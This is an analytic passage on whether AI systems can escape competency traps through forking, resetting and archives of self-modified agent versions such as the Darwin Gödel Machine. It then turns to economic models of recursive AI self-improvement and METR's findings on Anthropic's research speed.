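Turnover helped most when the world kept changing. March gave each feature a 2% chance of flipping each period, so a fixed set of beliefs loses half its advantage over guessing about every 17 periods. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose at first and then fell to the level of guessing, because everyone had come to agree and stopped learning. When each person had a 10% chance of leaving each period, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge.

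Resetting an agent resembles staff turnover only if the replacement is different. March noted that turnover would be much less useful for exploration if recruits already agreed with the organization's code. An agent restarted from the same saved copy is like such a recruit. To get the benefit March found, an owner would have to give the restarted agents different training, notes or instructions.

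*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* built on the simulation and also found that low levels of turnover help, and that free experimentation helps a great deal as long as it isn't excessive. Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, changed the simulation so that people learn directly from one another and have some knowledge that no code can transmit. They report that these changes qualify March's conclusions. Copying an entire AI system would copy even that kind of knowledge, so a group of agents might behave differently from March's employees.

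March also compared several independent projects with one coordinated effort. The independent projects will probably do worse on average, but the best of them may do better. Suppose the coordinated effort scores 1, while each of ten separate projects scores 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how the best of the ten does at different correlations between their results, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

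| Correlation between the ten projects | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 |
| 0.3 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 |

The ten projects beat the coordinated effort if the correlation is below about 0.58 and the owner can tell which project is best. The correlation among ten copies of one AI with the same data and instructions could easily be higher than that.

### What is worth forgetting

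A reset gives a rejected option another chance. In the 31% example, a learner reset twice would get three separate first tries and would reject the better option in all three only 3% of the time. But a reset also erases good discoveries, so after any one reset the learner still has a 31% chance of rejecting the better option. Resetting therefore helps the owner only if they save each version and compare them, which is a slow way of running parallel variants.

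An owner might do better by discarding only a system's older experience. Some evidence for this comes from retail banks in Illinois, which learned from competition. What they had learned recently seems to have helped them survive, but what they had learned in the more distant past seems to have made them more likely to fail, as a competency trap would.

This suggests deleting old lessons and keeping recent ones, which is easy for a system that dates its records. But age is only a rough guide to which lessons still hold. In March's model of a changing world, a belief that was right fifty periods ago keeps only 13% of its advantage over guessing. That figure applies to every belief because every feature of the modeled world is equally likely to change. In a laboratory, old notes on which chips are cheapest may be misleading, while an equally old proof is still valid.

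Deleting everything a system has learned can be very wasteful. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that animals' learning disappears when they die. It estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. At that rate, even if culture passes on only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, human knowledge grows about 100,000 times faster than through genes alone.

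AI developers usually train each new model from scratch, but the essay argues that this wastes relatively little computing power, because each new model uses much more than the last. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models combined would have used only 11% as much as the latest. The waste stays this small only if computing budgets keep growing. With a fixed stock of computers, as in Forethought's model, a laboratory that trained four models in a row with equal computing power would use only a quarter of the total on the fourth.

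### Experiments with an archive of past versions

The system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) combines saved copies with parallel variants. A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that changes itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement; this system uses tests instead of proofs. It starts with a simple coding agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stay fixed. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an earlier version of the agent, which rewrites part of its own code, and then tests the result on programming tasks. Every new version that can still edit code goes into an archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

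The chance of picking a version from the archive is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

A version that solves 50% of the tasks is at first about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves 20%. Once the stronger version has nine working children, the two are about equally likely to be picked.

The researchers compared this rule with two simpler ones on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several programming languages. The starting agent solved 20% of the SWE-bench tasks and 14% of the Polyglot tasks.

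| Which version the system builds on | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Any in the archive, by the rule above | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest that still works | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Comparing the rows shows that being able to return to the best version so far, as a reset allows, added about 16 points on each test. Keeping parallel variants, so that inferior versions could be built on too, added another 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

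The second benefit is less certain. Even with 200 tasks per version, the difference between two versions' scores has a sampling error of about 5 points. Polyglot used only 50 tasks, so its error is about 9 points. Three repeat runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its high score was probably not a fluke. The repeats don't show how much results vary under the simpler rules.

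Yudkowsky thought that deliberate human design explained nearly all of a firm's complex features and that selection through bankruptcy added very little. In this experiment, however, deliberate design needed selection. Without an archive, the same model gained only 3 points on SWE-bench over 80 rounds of changes.

Two versions in the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A system that built only on versions that beat their parents would have abandoned both. They may have been worse at first but a useful basis for later improvements, or they may have scored low by chance, since a score near 40% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points. An archive helps in either case because it keeps such versions available to build on.

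The improved code also worked with other models, which matters if an owner wants to copy a fork's skill. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting code. The agent that the system developed on Polyglot showed almost no gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 36.8% compared with 35.6%.

A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and incurred significant model fees. Only 51.3% of the new versions could still edit code, so the rest were wasted.

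In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the system so that it could also rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. They ran each design five times, for 100 rounds, on two tasks: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. The median scores on new tests were 0.710 and 0.372 with the archive, compared with 0 and 0.116 without it.

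The starting agent scored 0 on the first task because it answered in the wrong format, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning the right one. Runs without the archive varied widely, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.560 on that task. Removing the archive took away both saved copies and parallel variants, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

In the robot test, agents first worked on making the robot walk and then had to make it raise its body as high as possible. Standing tall is a fairly good answer, but jumping is better, and the new system nearly always found it. A version of the older system that the researchers had adapted to these tasks by hand also kept an archive, but it often stopped at standing tall. An archive gives a system alternatives to build on, but the system still has to generate the better idea.

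Zhang and colleagues write that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, they also held constant the tests and the rule for choosing which version to build on, so the system couldn't change how it explored.

### Who judges the variants, and when

Choosing among parallel variants by a poor signal can give a worse result than picking one at random. Suppose nine of an owner's ten variants use method A, which ends up yielding 6 a round, and one uses method B, which yields 10 with practice but always scores lower than A in the first round. An owner who keeps the best scorer from the first round will choose A and get 6, whereas picking a variant at random would give 6.4 on average. Adding more variants would not change the owner's choice.

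Testing is expensive, which gives developers a reason to judge early. The Darwin Gödel Machine gave each new version ten tasks and tested it further only if it did well enough. In the *Hyperagents* experiments, a version that failed a first small test in either task scored zero on all remaining questions in both. These rules save money on broken agents, but they could also reject a version that was about to become good.

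An archive keeps a new approach available even if it starts out weak, but doesn't guarantee it any practice. Suppose an archive holds twenty versions that solve 40% of the tasks and one, using a new approach, that solves 30%. If none of them has children yet, the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule picks the weaker version about 2% of the time. A new approach that needed ten rounds of work to overtake the others would be very unlikely to get that many in an 80-round run.

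Another way is to judge a version by its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by the results of a clade, meaning a version and all its descendants. If version X scores 45 and its children score 41, 40 and 38, while version Y scores 35 and its children score 44, 47 and 50, Y is the better one to build on.

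*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, too small a sample to show a clear advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50%. The system's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of the clade measure would be enough to simulate the theoretical Gödel machine. In practice, an owner has to estimate that value by producing descendants and testing them, so a slow starter still needs someone to pay for its early rounds.

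Gwern describes a more general trade-off between slow and fast signals. Death and bankruptcy are slow signals, but they measure what matters. Faster signals let a system learn much more from each attempt, but they may point in the wrong direction. A business that learned only whether it had gone bankrupt would have one yes-or-no result from which to judge billions of decisions. An AI developer could choose between variants by a benchmark in an afternoon or by profits after a year. The benchmark would allow hundreds of rounds of selection in that year, but Reed described the risk that little improves except the score.

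Patel relies on profits and losses to correct an AI-run firm, but they would reveal a competency trap only if someone outside the firm was using the better method. Patel thinks it is possible, though not inevitable, that one AI-run firm could copy itself into every industry. If that happened, its departments might compete with one another, but they would share an owner and perhaps a model, and no outside rival would be using the better method.

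### Paying for variants

Every variant uses computing power that could have gone to the best current design. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that training one large model is the best known way to turn a given amount of computing power into ability, and that splitting that power among many small models with different designs would be wasteful.

Suppose a model scores 0 with one unit of computing power and gains 1 point with every doubling. One run using 64 units scores 6, and eight runs using 8 units each, all with different designs, score 3 on average. The best of eight designs typically scores 1.42 standard deviations above their average, so splitting the computing power is better only if the designs' scores have a standard deviation of more than about 2.1 points. That is roughly what a model would gain from four times the computing power.

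Developers can instead test designs on a small scale and build the best one. In the example, testing eight designs with 1 unit each would leave 56 units for the best one, lowering its score by only about 0.2. According to the essay, OpenAI used small models to tune the training of GPT-4, and could predict some aspects of its performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. If each trial used a thousandth of the final run's computing power, a hundred trials would use only a tenth as much as the final run.

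A new design that overtakes the standard one only at a large scale will lose every small test, much as method B does on its first nine uses. A laboratory could avoid rejecting such designs by testing a few at full size, but then it would have to pay for most of the failures at full size too.

Variants of an agent's code and notes are much cheaper than variants of a model. The Darwin Gödel Machine never trained a model, so its only expense was running and testing its agents. If an owner had a thousand copies that each earned 6, assigning fifty of them to unfamiliar methods that yield only 3 would reduce income by 2.5%. The owner would also have to leave those fifty alone long enough to improve, even when benchmark results favored replacing them.

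Copying a firm also doesn't change anyone outside it. A copy of Seagate that set out to build small drives would have had the same engineers and prototypes, but it would still have needed to find a customer like Compaq.

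## If AI escaped the trap, would the skeptical argument fail?

Suppose an owner used copies of its AI so well that the AI always gave a better method enough practice. The skeptic could still point out that no firm has grown explosively, but would have lost one explanation for it. How much that matters depends on how much of firms' slowdown competency traps explain. If a firm's growth fell from 20% a year to 5% and traps accounted for 3 of those 15 points, growth without them would still have fallen to 8%. If traps accounted for 12 points, it would have fallen only to 17%.

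Three rival explanations could be true even if no one neglected a better method. Research may yield less as a field matures, a firm depends on an economy that grows slowly, and large groups are hard to coordinate.

### Other reasons why firms slow down

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because the industry put in far more labour and capital. Intel's steady progress, Naam's main example, therefore took ever more effort.

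Research productivity could decline even in an industry that always chose the best available method. It could also decline in an industry caught in a competency trap, because a field that keeps refining one approach will find less and less in it while an untried approach still has plenty to offer. Research productivity figures can't separate these two causes, so a skeptic who cites them may be counting part of the trap's effect twice.

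Dependence on the wider economy has less to do with methods, since even a laboratory with no customers needs money for chips and permission to build data centers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. They also distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate while economic output did not.

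Hanson makes a similar point in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (Overcoming Bias). A nation would not get rich by training most of its people in mathematics and selling their advice, because the world buys little mathematical advice. He adds that programmers' total wages have not noticeably risen, though economists would expect them to if AI had made programmers much more productive.

Doubling the number of researchers working at once usually produces less than twice the output, because some duplicate each other's work and all of them spend time coordinating. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, explains that a corporation can do work that divides into pieces one person can handle, such as designing every part of a smartphone. But ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have invented general relativity.

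These costs matter more for AI because copying makes it easy to add workers. Patel, quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, estimates that an automated researcher would do about fifty times as much work in a week as a human one. If progress rose only with the square root of effort, fifty times the effort would give about seven times the progress.

### Competing firms are already parallel variants

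A skeptic can also reply that a market already does what forking and resetting would do. Firms try different methods side by side, customers choose between them, losing firms go bankrupt and new ones enter. When Seagate neglected the small drive, Conner sold it instead. Because rivals get the market out of any trap that catches only one firm, the economy should already have most of the benefit that AI is expected to get from copying, yet it has grown steadily, without an explosion.

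One answer is that a new firm must relearn most of what the failed firm knew, while a fork keeps it. Suppose a new firm has twenty years before a rival displaces it and spends the first five catching up, which leaves fifteen for making progress. A fork that started where its predecessor stopped would have all twenty, so it would get 1.33 times as much done. A constant advantage like this makes growth faster but doesn't make it keep speeding up. For steady growth to accelerate, the advantage would have to keep growing, as it would if there were more to learn each time. If catching up took ten years and later fifteen, the fork would get 2 and then 4 times as much done.

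New firms probably relearn less than this answer implies, because they hire experienced people, buy machines that other firms have spent years improving, and read published research. The higher costs that Igami estimated for newcomers may partly reflect relearning, but other firms in the market still use the knowledge that a new firm lacks. Relearning seems too small a cost to explain why markets haven't exploded.

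A better answer concerns the supply of researchers. Forethought describes economist Charles Jones's 1995 model, in which ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Technology still grows exponentially because it has allowed the population to grow exponentially, and more people produce more ideas. Better chips don't create more chip engineers, so the pace of growth in this model depends on how quickly the number of researchers rises, however good firms are at choosing methods.

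Better AI software creates more AI researchers, because if an AI needs half as much computing power to do the same work, the same chips can run twice as many copies. No market of human firms has had such a direct feedback loop, so steady growth in those markets is weak evidence about AI. The longer historical record also gives the skeptic less support. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years, the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, so growth sped up during the long period when better technology supported more people.

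### A condition for accelerating growth

Whether AI research would speed up in the same way depends on two opposing effects, which Forethought takes from Jones's model. In that model:

software progress per year = δ × L^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the level of software, measured by how much it gets out of a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is each researcher's productivity. λ is the return to more research effort. Doubling the effort doubles progress when λ is 1 and multiplies it by 1.41 when λ is 0.5. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

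Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. The amount of research labour is then proportional to S, because better software runs more researchers on the same chips. Substituting this for L and dividing by S gives the growth rate:

growth rate of software = q × S^(λ−β)

Here q is research efficiency, including the effect of the fixed stock of computers. If λ is greater than β, each improvement adds enough researchers to outweigh the greater difficulty of the next one, and growth accelerates. Growth is exponential if the two are equal and slows if λ is smaller.

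Suppose λ − β is 0.2. A tenfold rise in S then multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.2, or 1.58. A competency trap would lower q, because researchers would spend their effort refining the current design instead of developing one with more potential. If q halved during the same tenfold rise, the growth rate would be 0.5 × 1.58 = 0.79 times its starting value, so growth would slow even though λ is greater than β.

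The table shows the growth rate as a multiple of its starting value.

| Rise in S | λ − β = 0.2, no trap | λ − β = 0.2, q halves once | λ − β = 0.2, q halves with every tenfold rise | λ − β = −0.2, no trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 100 times | 2.51 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 times | 3.98 | 1.99 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A trap that halves q once only delays the acceleration, and the growth rate returns to its starting value once S has grown to 32 times its initial size. A trap that keeps deepening has the same effect as raising β by 0.3. In this example, that makes the growth rate fall instead of rise, so escaping the trap would decide whether growth accelerated. If λ − β were 0.5, growth would accelerate even with the deepening trap.

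In the last column, λ is below β, and growth slows even without a trap. If an AI in that position had a trap and escaped it, doubling its q, its growth rate would double at first, but it would return to its old value after a 32-fold rise in S and keep falling. A skeptic who is confident that λ is below β therefore doesn't need the competency trap to argue that growth will slow.

Thorstad's figures for chips don't show that λ is below β, however. If capacity doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, it rose about three million times, while research effort had to rise eighteen times. With λ equal to 1, β would be about 0.19, since 3,000,000^0.19 is roughly 18. A smaller λ would shrink β in proportion, so λ would be about five times β either way. If faster chips had supplied all the researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply. But improving chips also takes factories and a great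 deal of money, which faster chips do not supply, so the figures don't show that chip-making could have accelerated this way. Still, falling research productivity isn't enough to prove the skeptic right, because the fall has to outpace the extra research effort that each improvement makes available.

### How strong is the loop now?

People still do much of the research in AI laboratories, and experiments take computing power, so the simple formula exaggerates the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues use a fuller condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning growth that keeps speeding up without more people or computers. It requires that:

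return to research × research effort gained from better AI × AI ability gained from better software > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research (λ/β in the earlier notation) at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and on that scale the last term is about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%.

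The researchers had almost no direct evidence on the middle term, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

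Naam's estimate that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger looks far more pessimistic, but a lower estimate of the productivity gain would bring the two close together. The first two rows below use the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop would need to be |
|---|---|---|
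| 1.4 times | 2.1% | 7.3 times |
| 2 times | 4.4% | 3.6 times |
| 4 times | 9.1% | 1.8 times |

Naam also gives a reason to distrust the more impressive figures. According to OpenAI's internal data, its models completed 86% of research tasks without human help when the tasks would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. If ten such tasks depended on one another, and success on each were independent, a model would complete all ten only 22% of the time. In the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models could complete research tasks about 15 minutes long 80% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on METR coding tasks three hours long. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain fully.

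The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year. That figure would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to roughly 7% a point, so their 9% would pass it. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

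Two of the paper's co-authors conclude in a note for METR (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who are more doubtful. They estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

### What METR found at Anthropic

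In newer evidence published on 5 November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

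METR also saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress in the following twelve months. It has little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Hanson doubts the doubling more strongly and lists other explanations, including training aimed at the benchmarks.

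Even if the pace of research did double, that would not show that the condition holds, because the condition assumes that people and computers stay fixed, and Anthropic kept adding computing power. An AI could double the pace of research while still needing more chips every year to maintain that pace.

The study suggests that the middle term may be rising. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive as working without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the two models were four points apart on the index, the gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. If they were ten points apart, it would be 7%. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, and individual productivity is not the same as a company's speed. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the return is rising,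 so their 9%, an average over more than a year, may be lower than the present value.

### A burst of growth that ends

The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could happen if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps that each cost 1. If AI makes the second step ten times cheaper, the total cost falls from 2 to 1.1, and if it makes it a hundred times cheaper, the total falls to 1.01. The total cost can't fall by more than half unless the first step improves too.

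They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, as when it makes an existing model run faster, and less with new architectures (the basic designs of models), which take many resources to test. A laboratory that used its AI wherever results came quickly would therefore make rapid progress on its current design and then stall, as it would in a competency trap. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an AI to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that several observers think AI has so far picked only the low ones, meaning the easiest improvements.

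Escaping the trap would help, because the owner could make some copies work on new architectures despite poor early results, but the copies would also have to be capable of that work. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones reached a strict version of this conclusion, which New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains without equations. In their model, automating invention leads to accelerating growth only if the automation is complete. If people still have to do a sufficiently important part, growth stays steady.

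Skeptics sometimes argue from a much longer record than that of firms. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that the Earth still exists in its present form, so every self-reinforcing process in its history must have reached a limit. That is a good reason to expect a limit for AI too, but it doesn't show how far away the limit is.

Forethought identifies one likely limit, the generation time, which is how long each trip round the loop takes. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described what would happen if AI did the research behind faster chips. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months and so on, and speed would become infinite after four years. This requires the generation time to keep shrinking toward zero, which Forethought considers very unlikely because designing, training and testing a new system always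 takes some time.

Suppose no doubling could take less than three months. After the fourth doubling, at three years and nine months, speed would double every three months. The skeptic would be right that growth had levelled off into an ordinary exponential, but speed would still be rising sixteen-fold every year.
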